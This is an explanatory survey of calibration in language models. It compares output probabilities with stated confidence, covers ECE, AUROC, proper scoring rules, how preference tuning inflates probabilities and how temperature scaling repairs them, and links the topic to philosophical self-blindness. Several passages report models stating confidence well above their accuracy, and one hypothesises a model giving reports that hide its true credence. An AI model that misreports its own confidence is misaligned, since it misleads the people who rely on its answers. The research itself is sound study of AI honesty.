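# Output probabilities, stated confidence and partial self-blindness in language models

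## Calibration, degrees of belief and the question of self-blindness

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, so every answer it gives has a probability. Users can also ask the model how sure it is, and it will reply in words or with a percentage. This stated confidence often disagrees with the computed probabilities. Machine-learning researchers study the disagreement mainly because people who rely on a model's answers usually see only the text. The disagreement also bears on an older problem in the philosophy of self-knowledge, which is whether a rational thinker could hold a belief, or hold it to a certain degree, and be unable to discover this by introspection.

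Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions. It assigns each of its answers a probability of 0.7, and 70 of them are right. After each answer, the user asks how sure the model is, and it always replies "95% sure".

The 0.7 is the model's *output probability*: the probability it assigns to an answer, read from its distribution over next tokens. For an answer *a* of *k* tokens, given to a question *q*, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens in turn:

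$$P(a \mid q) = P(a_1 \mid q) \times P(a_2 \mid q, a_1) \times \cdots \times P(a_k \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{k-1}).$$

Each factor depends on the question and on the tokens already in place. A two-token answer whose first token has probability 0.875, and whose second has probability 0.8 given the first, has an output probability of 0.7. Many researchers prefer the geometric mean of the factors, which is 0.84 for this answer, so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. The score also depends a good deal on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before them. The average score rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt under which the models had given those answers. An output probability is therefore the probability of an answer in a particular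 context, which in the example is the context in which the model answered.

Some companies do not publish these probabilities, but researchers can still ask the model the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, drew 20 further answers to each question and measured the share that did not contradict the original. An advantage of this method over counting tokens is that it treats "1961" and "August 4, 1961" as the same answer.

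The "95% sure" is the model's *stated confidence*, the confidence it gives in words or numbers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that the output probability exists by construction, whereas a stated confidence exists only once someone asks for it.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if it agrees with the frequency of being right: of the answers held at 70%, 70% are correct. Calibration belongs to a set of answers and never to a single one, since a single answer is simply right or wrong. The usual measure of failure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts *N* answers into *M* bins by their confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and computes

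$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in bin *m*, acc(*B*ₘ) is the share of them that are right, and conf(*B*ₘ) is their average confidence. A lower error means better calibration. In the example, all 100 answers have the same output probability and so fall in one bin. The error is |0.70 − 0.70| = 0, so the output probabilities are perfectly calibrated. The stated confidences also share a bin, but their error is |0.70 − 0.95| = 0.25, which means the model's statements are overconfident by 25 percentage points.

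Confidence scores can have an ECE of zero without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 70% of the time, for example, assigning 0.7 to every answer gives an ECE of zero. The ability to rank right answers above wrong ones is called *discrimination*, and its standard measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1.

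The example has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which make 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The stated confidence is 95% for both answers in each pair, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. Any constant report gives the same result, as does the output probability in this example, which is always 0.7.

The two properties can vary independently. If 50 of the answers have an output probability of 0.9 and 45 of them are right, while the other 50 have 0.5 and 25 are right, the total is still 70 and the ECE is still 0. But the right answer now has the higher score in 1,125 of the 2,100 pairs and ties in 850, so the AUROC is (1,125 + 425) / 2,100, or about 0.74. Adding 0.05 to every score would raise the ECE to 0.05 without changing the AUROC, because the order of the answers would stay the same. A third measure, the Brier score, depends on both properties. It is the mean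 squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It is 0.21 for a constant 0.7, about 0.27 for a constant 0.95, and 0.17 for the scores split between 0.9 and 0.5.

Real systems show similar patterns. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a forecasting model's stated probabilities with those from a probe, a simple readout that researchers fit to the model's internal activations. The two discriminate equally well, with an AUROC of about 0.76 each, but the probe is better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. Forecasts that the model stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time, which is close to the invented figures above. The model that always says "95% sure" also has close real counterparts. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned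 models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong.

Poor discrimination limits a model's usefulness even when its calibration is good. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, find AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 in published work on realistic factual questions. They simulate a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to discard 52% of its correct ones.

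### Pretraining and preference tuning

Developers train language models in stages, which affect both output probabilities and stated confidence. In *pretraining*, an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's parameters over a very large body of text so that it gives more probability to the token that came next. A model with no other training is called a pretrained or base model. Developers usually then train it on examples of instructions with suitable replies, which is called *instruction tuning*. *Preference tuning* makes the model more likely to produce responses that people rate highly. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, developers fit a second network, the reward model, to their judgements, and the language model is trained to produce text that the reward model scores highly.

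Pretraining rewards a model for assigning the right probabilities to continuations, while preference tuning rewards it for producing whatever raters like. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe base models as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and they hold that instruction tuning and RLHF damage that calibration even where accuracy improves. The damage extends to the output probabilities themselves. The example is therefore simpler than most real models, because its output probability is perfectly calibrated and only its stated confidence is badly inflated.

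### Two ways for a report to go wrong

The statement is miscalibrated, because the model says 95% and is right 70% of the time. It may also misreport the model's *credence*, or degree of belief in a proposition, which is usually expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A person with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow thinks rain is more likely than not, and would ordinarily regard 70 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. A stated confidence is a *faithful report* if it matches the speaker's own credence, whether or not that credence is accurate, and is unfaithful otherwise.

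Yona and colleagues defined a faithfulness score in their 2024 paper. For each assertion in a response, they take the difference between how decisively the response states it and how confident the model is in it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. They average these differences and subtract the result from 1. The table gives this score and the ECE for four speakers who each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

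| Credence | Accuracy | Report | Calibrated? (ECE of the report) | Faithful? (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | yes (0) | yes (1) |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.95 | no (0.25) | no (0.75) |
| 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.95 | no (0.25) | yes (1) |
| 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.7 | yes (0) | no (0.75) |

The speaker who is 95% sure but says 70% is the unusual case. It is right 70% of the time, so an evaluator who checked its reports only against the answers would find nothing to correct, but the reports misrepresent how sure it is. Yona and colleagues describe how a model might get into this position. Suppose its training text included conspiracy material that made it very confident of a falsehood. If it hedges that claim as heavily as its accuracy requires ("I think so, but I'm really not sure"), the hedge is calibrated but hides the model's confidence.

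The two faults also need different remedies. Someone who is 95% sure, says so, and is right 70% of the time needs to learn more about the subject, or learn how often such convictions are wrong. Someone who is 70% sure but says 95% already has the information needed to correct the report. For this reason, Yona and colleagues argued in 2026 that faithful reporting is a feasible aim for language models even if perfect factual accuracy is not. A faithful report only has to match the model's internal state, which can in principle be computed from the model itself.

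Some evidence suggests that the two standards diverge in practice. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) scored models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Faithfulness stayed fairly stable across tasks, mostly between 0.64 and 0.78, while accuracy fluctuated. Such scores depend on the estimate of the model's internal confidence and on the meaning assigned to its words. The second is a difficulty because, as Liu and Cohan (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, a model might consistently say "perhaps" when its confidence is high. They tested 13 models for such private meanings and found that the confidence behind a given phrase shifted from one task to another. A percentage is much less open to a private meaning, which is one reason to use "95%" in the example.

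### The question

The record of the 100 questions gives the values in two columns of the table, an accuracy of 0.7 and a report of 0.95, but not the model's credence. If the credence is the output probability of 0.7, the report is unfaithful. If the credence is 0.95 and the output probability is only a fact about how the model generates text, the report is faithful and the model is sincerely overconfident. Counting more right and wrong answers cannot show which description is correct.

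On the first of them, the model resembles what the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker called a *self-blind* creature. A creature is self-blind with respect to some kind of mental state if it is in such states and has the concept of them, but lacks introspective access to them. It may still discover them as an outsider would, for instance by observing its own behaviour, as Shoemaker allows in a passage quoted in *Shoemaker on self-blindness* (Byrne and Paul, 2015). Shoemaker held that no rational creature with ordinary mental states and the concepts for them could be self-blind. He directed this claim against theories that liken introspection to perception, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) recounts.

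The model in the example is at most partly self-blind. When asked for the capital of Australia, it gives the answer it favours, so it has no evident trouble reporting *what* it believes. Its trouble is in reporting how strongly it believes it. *Partial self-blindness* is self-blindness limited to some attitudes, or to some features of them, such as their degree.

A model that misreports its credence is not necessarily blind to it. A salesman who tells a customer he is 95% sure that a part will arrive on Friday may know that he is only 70% sure. A model with a credence of 0.7 would be blind to it only if it had no way to learn that number except as an outsider would, for example by going through a log of its past answers and counting how often they agreed. Some findings about the inside of models suggest such blindness but do not settle the matter. For example, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness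 Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' activations contain well-calibrated information about accuracy, while their stated confidence varies along a separate, almost perpendicular direction.

None of this amounts to self-blindness unless the model's output probabilities are degrees of belief. An output probability is primarily the probability that the model will produce certain words, and Kim and Kang caution that it need not be a probability of being correct, let alone a belief. But if the 0.7 is the model's degree of belief, is the model blind to it?

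## Why a model's output probabilities are calibrated, and what preference tuning changes

Pretraining adjusts a network to reduce its *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. A token with probability 0.9 costs 0.105, and a token with probability 0.1 costs 2.303. Suppose that a certain passage continues with "yes" in 70% of the texts where it occurs and with "no" in the others. If a model gives "yes" the probability *q*, its average loss on this passage is

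$$L(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1-q).$$

The slope of this function is −0.7/*q* + 0.3/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = 0.7. The average loss is 0.611 for a prediction of 0.7, 0.765 for 0.9, and 0.693 for 0.5, so too much confidence and too little both raise the loss. Statisticians call a loss whose average is lowest at the true frequency a *proper scoring rule*. The Brier score is another example. Some natural-looking penalties are not proper, such as the distance between the prediction and the outcome. Its average is 0.7(1 − *q*) + 0.3*q*, or 0.7 − 0.4*q*, which is lowest at *q* = 1, so training on it would push the model to predict the more likely outcome with certainty.

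The 70% in this argument is how often a continuation appears in text. Suppose that 80% of the sentences beginning "Humans use only" continue with "ten percent of their brains". A perfect predictor of text would give that continuation a probability of 0.8, even though the claim is false. Log loss therefore calibrates a model to what people write. The model's probabilities match the truth only on questions where people write the right answer about as often as those probabilities imply, which may be the case for the capital of France but not for popular myths.

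### From tokens to answers

Calibration over the next token does not obviously give calibration over answers, because a model can express the same answer in different ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain when we should expect it to. They sample 50 responses to a question, group them by meaning, and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. The model is calibrated over answers if this share matches how often the largest group is right.

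Their argument starts from a model that fails this test, such as one where the share is 70% but the answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every string in the largest group, until the group's total is 0.6, would cut the average loss on whether the answer falls in that group from 0.696 to 0.673. Pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated over answers exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss.

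The rest of the argument is less secure. It assumes that training finds the improvements that are easy for the network to learn, and that this one is easy. The second assumption is demanding because the model writes one token at a time. To make all the Paris answers less likely, it has to change the probabilities of the first token, so it needs an estimate of how likely it is to end up with a Paris answer. Nakkiran and colleagues have proved only weaker versions of the two assumptions.

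The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated over answers when the network can predict the spread of its own answers from the question alone. In more than 650 experiments on trivia, factual questions and mathematics, nearly all the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. When base models wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems, calibration broke down and the models became underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples. This fits the theory, since a model that needs several steps to reach an answer cannot predict that answer before it starts.

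A more direct test fitted base models of five sizes with small trainable add-ons, each of which had to output the distribution of the model's answers immediately after the question. Where the add-ons did this well, the underlying models were also better calibrated. This supports the mechanism but does not establish it, because the test covered only one set of mathematics problems. If the mechanism is right, a calibrated base model carries information about its likely answers before it writes any of them, though it may not be able to state that information when asked.

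The theory applies only to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore don't apply it to TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, where a model's probabilities may match the training text but still be miscalibrated about the facts.

### Question format and P(True)

The experimental evidence predates this explanation. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, found that two early language models, BERT and RoBERTa, were calibrated on text similar to the task data they had been trained on. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied models from the AI company Anthropic with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, provided the prompt labelled the options with letters and the model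 answered with one.

The multiple-choice format removes the problem of paraphrase. Without it, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability between them, and neither figure is the model's confidence that Washington is the answer. Calibration also improved with model size and when the prompt contained a few solved examples. Nakkiran and colleagues found no effect of size on calibration over sampled answers, so the effect of size may be specific to the multiple-choice format. The large models were also well calibrated on TruthfulQA, which shows that the gap between an answer's probability as text and its probability of being true is not inevitable. Perhaps the gap narrows when the true answer is listed beside the popular one.

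When Kadavath and colleagues made a small change to the format of multiple-choice questions, replacing the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. With only concrete options, a model just has to judge which is most plausible, whereas "none of the above" requires it to judge whether each of the others is correct, which is closer to having a degree of belief in each.

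They therefore asked the model for that judgement directly. In their method, *P(True)*, the prompt shows a question and a proposed answer, then asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "(A)". This is still an output probability, but it is the model's estimate that an answer is correct, whereas the probability of "George Washington" is how likely the model is to produce that name. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on answers taken from existing tests, except that it was overconfident near 0 and 1.

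The model's own answers were harder for it to judge. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model may rate its own answers as plausible simply because it tends to produce them. With no solved examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability the model gave that an answer was correct, was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. Adding twenty examples made it reasonably calibrated but mostly didn't improve how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, especially when answers were short.

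In a further experiment, the researchers trained the models to predict, from a question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly, called P(IK) for "I know". For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers from the model and used the fraction that were correct as the training target. The largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, but only 0.606 on a passage-completion task that the training had not covered. A predictor might learn only which questions are hard in general, so the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each predictor did somewhat better on its own model than on the other, so part of what it learned was specific to that model.

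### Base models and tuned models

Kadavath and colleagues also briefly examined models after RLHF and found them badly miscalibrated. The best-known demonstration came the following year in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots confidence against accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The points for the pretrained GPT-4 lie close to the diagonal of perfect calibration, but they depart from it significantly after post-training (OpenAI's term for everything that follows pretraining, including RLHF). The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of academic and professional exams, so the model did not lose calibration because it lost knowledge. Post-training even greatly improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, where the base model was only slightly ahead of GPT-3.5, which shows that a procedure can make a model's answers more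 accurate while making its probabilities less calibrated.

Large developers have mostly stopped publishing such comparisons. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Newer evidence comes mainly from researchers working with smaller open models.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and a version trained on examples of good replies were both fairly well calibrated. The third version, which had also undergone *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), was significantly miscalibrated. DPO trains a model on people's comparisons of responses without a separate reward model. The results suggest that the change in training objective caused the miscalibration, because training on example replies still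 uses log loss and DPO does not.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, found the same pattern on MMLU in four families of models. The tuned versions were consistently overconfident, and the tuned Gemma-3-12B had an average ECE of 23.68%. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, report errors between 14% and 20% for four models after RLHF or DPO. Their figures may be higher than is typical because they deliberately chose poorly calibrated models. They found the official Llama-3.1-8B decently calibrated and used a DPO-tuned variant instead.

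However, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the post-trained Qwen3 models had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than their base versions, at every size and by all three confidence measures. Post-training covers many procedures, and they do not necessarily all hurt calibration. The prompt also affects measured calibration. In Kim and Kang's prompt experiment, which covered 20 combinations of tuned model and dataset, the output probabilities were too low in 18 combinations when measured after a bare question, but too high in all 20 when measured in the prompt that had produced the answers. A base model and a tuned model may suit different prompts, so a single comparison of their calibration can partly reflect the choice of prompt.

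On balance the evidence supports a common tendency towards overconfidence after preference tuning, with exceptions.

### How preference tuning distorts probabilities

The usual objective of preference tuning has two parts. The model should produce responses with a high reward, and it should not move too far from the model it started as. If π₀ is the original distribution over responses, π the new one and *r*(*y*) the reward for response *y*, training seeks the π that maximises

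$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of π from π₀, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The number β sets the price of moving away. The best distribution is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where *Z* is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for *r*(*y*) and put the result into the objective. The objective becomes β ln *Z* minus β times the divergence of π from π\*, and it is highest when that divergence is zero.

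Each response's probability is thus multiplied by exp(*r*/β). Suppose a calibrated model gives two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the first earns a reward 1 higher than the second, and β is 0.5. The odds of the first answer are multiplied by *e*², about 7.39, and its probability rises from 0.7 to about 0.945. Over many such questions, the model's favoured answer is still right 70% of the time, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.245 and its average log loss from 0.611 to 0.911.

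Developers may still have reason to like the result, because the responses improve even though the probabilities become less well calibrated. A model that draws its answers at random in proportion to their probabilities is right 58% of the time before the change (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) and about 68% of the time after it.

Tuning distorts the probabilities even when the reward is accurate. Reward models are usually built on the assumption that the reward difference between two responses equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 70% of raters prefer the first answer, its advantage is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.847, which matches the raters' split exactly. But the original model already had the same 70 to 30 split. With β at 1, tuning multiplies its odds of 7 to 3 by 7 to 3 again, which counts the same evidence twice and raises the probability to 0.845. With β at 0.5,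 the evidence is counted three times and the probability becomes 0.927.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence of tuned models to *preference collapse*, the tendency of a tuned model to favour a preferred response more strongly than people do. They argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right. The calculation shows one way this can happen, but it describes the optimum of the objective, which actual training may not reach. It also does not by itself explain why a tendency learned from comparing whole responses should extend to single letters.

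Rewards can also favour the less probable answer. In the example, an advantage of 1 for the second answer would cut the first answer's probability from 0.7 to 0.24, making the second more probable. This would raise accuracy if the raters are right more often than the original model, and lower it if they are right less often.

Preference tuning complicates the case of the model that has an output probability of 0.7 but states 95% confidence. If output probabilities are degrees of belief (a large assumption), that model has an accurate credence but reports it inaccurately. If tuning then raises the output probability to 0.945, the stated 95% is as badly calibrated as before, but it differs from the output probability by only half a percentage point. On the same assumption, the model's credence is now overconfident, and its report of that credence is nearly accurate. The description "accurate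 credence, inaccurate report" therefore fits pretrained models better than tuned ones, although most of the models that people ask for their confidence are tuned.

### Temperature scaling

*Temperature scaling* can undo part of the distortion. It divides the network's raw score for each token, called a *logit*, by the same number *T* before converting the scores to probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling so that they sum to 1. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. In the example, a temperature of about 3.36 brings 0.945 back to 0.7. Researchers usually choose *T* by minimising log loss on questions with known answers, which is the kind of loss that originally favoured calibration.

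Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of their RLHF models on three different tests. The same temperature worked for all three, which suggests that tuning had sharpened the probabilities fairly uniformly. They warned that more intensive training might cause miscalibration that no temperature can correct, and later corrections have been less complete. Luo and colleagues used a separate temperature for each MMLU subject on the tuned Gemma-3-12B, but this only reduced its average expected calibration error (ECE) from 23.68% to 9.75%.

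Xiao and colleagues fitted temperatures on a mixture of three question sets, then tested them on new questions from that mixture and on a separate set of science questions. The table gives the ECE before and after scaling.

| Model | Same mixture: before | Same mixture: after | Science questions: before | Science questions: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B (DPO) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.121 | 0.068 |
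| Vicuna-7B (RLHF) | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.085 | 0.022 |
| OLMo 2-7B (DPO) | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0.116 |
| Mistral-7B (DPO) | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.099 |

The error falls in every case, but for OLMo and Mistral much of the benefit disappears on the science questions. When Xiao and colleagues instead trained the models further with log loss on 3,000 questions and their answers, the Llama model's error on the same mixture fell to 0.024.

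The repair is limited partly because a single temperature can reverse only uniform sharpening. For example, a model might give its favoured answer a probability of 0.7 on each of two questions before tuning. If that answer has a reward advantage of 1 on the first question and 0 on the second, tuning raises the first probability to 0.945 and leaves the second at 0.7. The temperature that restores the first to 0.7 lowers the second to 0.56.

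Temperature scaling also cannot change the ranking of the answers to one question. It raises every probability to the same positive power, which preserves their order, so the model's favoured answer and its accuracy stay the same. It can, however, change the ranking of different questions by confidence. Suppose a model gives its favoured answer 0.60 on a question with two options, and 0.64 on a question with four options where the other three have 0.12 each. At a temperature of 2, the 0.60 becomes 0.55 and the 0.64 becomes 0.43, so the order reverses. This cannot happen when every question has only two options, so the AUROC stays the same in that case.

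The correction also needs information from outside the tuned model, usually known right answers. Luo and colleagues instead used a base model's probabilities. They chose the temperature that brought the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's, using only questions on which both favoured the same answer. Where the two disagree, the base model's confidence concerns a different answer and tends to understate how often the tuned model is right. On MMLU, this method reduced Gemma's calibration error to 8.60%, slightly lower than scaling with known answers did. It also worked with models from different companies, reducing the calibration error of OpenAI's GPT-4o on medical questions from 21.23% to 6.99% when Google's Gemma-3-12B was the base model.

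Choosing the temperature this way makes the probabilities better forecasts, but it does not show that GPT-4o already had the corrected probabilities. Those depend on a comparison with another company's model, which GPT-4o cannot access when it answers.

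## How far stated confidence departs from output probabilities

To compare stated confidence with output probabilities, researchers first need the model to state its confidence, and the simplest method is to ask for a number. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked models for their best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that it was correct. In some versions the model gave the probability in a second reply, or made several guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers used the guess it rated most likely. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, also tried a version in which the model states its confidence in each step of its reasoning and the researchers multiply the figures, so that five steps at 90% each give an overall confidence of 59%.

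Researchers can also ask the model to choose from a list of phrases, such as "almost certain" and "likely", and convert its choice to a number. Tian and colleagues tried two conversions. The first used a survey of 123 people about what the phrases mean to them. The second used questions with known answers and gave each phrase a value equal to the model's accuracy when it chose that phrase. On science questions, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.148 with the survey values and 0.028 with the accuracy-based ones. The accuracy-based values make better forecasts, but they hide overstatement, because if a model is right 60% of the time when it says "almost certain", the phrase is converted to 60%.

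In *Confidence Under the Hood*, Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) fixed the values of the confidence phrases in advance, from 1 for "very certain" to 0 for "very uncertain". They presented each answer as coming from an unnamed language model, to keep the model from favouring its own answers. In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) allowed only the words "certain" and "uncertain".

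When a model writes at length, its hedges also convey confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* uses a separate language model, called a judge, to rate how decisive each step of the text sounds, from 0 to 1. On short texts, the judge's ratings correlated with people's at 0.884.

A stated confidence number is a string of tokens, so it has its own output probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a measure that uses them. After the model writes "0.", the measure takes an average over the possible next digits, weighted by their probabilities, with each digit counted as the middle of its range. A model with a 60% chance of writing 9 and a 40% chance of writing 7 gets 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75, or 0.87. This gives a finer-grained version of the model's stated confidence, but it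 may still differ from the probability the model assigns to the answer itself.

Models sometimes give no usable confidence number. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) could extract one from only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies on one test with one prompt wording, although the model usually gave one with other wordings. An average over the readable replies can therefore leave out a large and unrepresentative share of the answers.

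### What counts as a gap

The studies also measure disagreement in different ways. Many report which score has the lower calibration error or the higher AUROC, which compares each score with whether the answers are correct, not with the other score. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, gives every answer an output probability of 50%, and always states 90% confidence. Both scores have an expected calibration error of 20 percentage points, even though they differ by 40 points on every answer.

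Other studies measure the rank correlation between the two scores, which is 1 if both put the answers in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Rank correlation doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, so a model that always states 20 points more than its output probability still gets a correlation of 1.

Even if output probabilities are credences, neither measure shows whether a report is faithful, because that depends on the difference between stated confidence and output probability for each answer.

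### The early comparisons

Tian and colleagues tested five tuned models (ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat) on trivia, science questions and common misconceptions. They sampled ten answers to each question and used the share of the most common one in place of token probabilities. When the models made a single guess, their stated confidence had a lower calibration error than this share in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and test.

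The improvement was often small. On the science questions, GPT-4's error was 0.219 for the sampled share and 0.201 for the stated figure. The error for the stated figure fell to 0.056 when the model had to make four guesses, which Tian and colleagues liken to the finding that people are less overconfident after considering alternatives. Claude 1's stated confidence was worse calibrated than its sampled share on two of the three tests, and on all three it did worse by a measure that rewards accuracy among the most confident answers.

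In this experiment, the two scores could belong to different answers, because the sampled share was for the most common of ten answers and the stated confidence was for the guess the model made when asked for a guess and its confidence. The results show that asking a tuned model for its confidence often gives a better-calibrated forecast than sampling it ten times, but they do not show how far stated confidence departs from the output probability of the same answer.

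Later studies were less favourable to stated confidence. Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and LLaMA 2, and found that the stated figures lay mostly between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five. Methods that used the models' internal probabilities were slightly better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. In one case their AUROC was 0.605, compared with 0.522 for stated confidence, though neither was much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

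Ni and colleagues tested four models on questions that people had typed into Google. ChatGPT's answers were correct 42% of the time, but its stated confidence was "uncertain" only 21% of the time. Its stated confidence matched whether the answer was correct in 53% of cases, while its output probabilities, sorted into high and low, matched in 67%. The comparison favoured the probabilities because the researchers used questions with known answers to choose the cutoff between high and low, but made no such adjustment to stated confidence. The best cutoff also varied considerably between question sets.

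Ni and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.13 to 0.38 between output probability and stated confidence across models and question sets. Stated confidence had only two values, so the correlation could not reach 1, but this limit explains only part of the shortfall. If ChatGPT had said "uncertain" for exactly the 21% of answers with the lowest output probabilities, the correlation would have been about 0.71, but it was 0.22. When the researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by output probability and compared the group averages, the correlation was at least 0.75 in six of eight cases. Stated confidence therefore tends to follow output probability over many answers, but is a poor indicator of the probability of any one answer.

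### Overstatement in recent models

Karmakar and Chatterjee audited 15 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and based their main results on five instruction-tuned ones from different developers. They used five tests and five wordings of each prompt, with 500 questions for every combination. The gap was widest on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test with ten options. The five models answered only 16% to 29% of its questions correctly. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their average output probability on the same questions. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal did not change the direction of the gap in any model.

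The models in these averages differ in how well calibrated their output probabilities were. On MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.2-3B's output probabilities were fairly well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.085, but its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.625. It is close to the example of the model that always states "95% sure". Gemma-3-4B was badly overconfident on both measures, with an ECE of 0.497 for output probabilities and 0.783 for stated confidence.

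On the four easier tests, the difference in calibration error was usually close to zero or favoured the stated confidence, though individual results ranged from −0.32 to +0.30. One likely reason is that a model's stated confidence changes less from test to test than its accuracy does, so a high stated confidence is closer to its actual accuracy on an easy test.

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, asked two models with about 2 billion parameters to identify food in 100 photographs, choosing from four options, and repeated the test after blurring, darkening or otherwise degrading the images. Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. Its stated confidence usually distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, while the average probability of the answer's tokens usually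 did so with an AUROC above 0.9. The other model, SmolVLM, rarely stated a confidence.

The title is stronger than these figures support. Qwen2-VL got 99 of the 100 undamaged photographs right, so its AUROC of 0.92 there depends on how a single mistake ranked. It made the most mistakes under severe darkness, where it got only 22 right. Its output probabilities had an AUROC of 0.62 in that condition, slightly below the 0.68 of its stated confidence, and the average of each had barely fallen.

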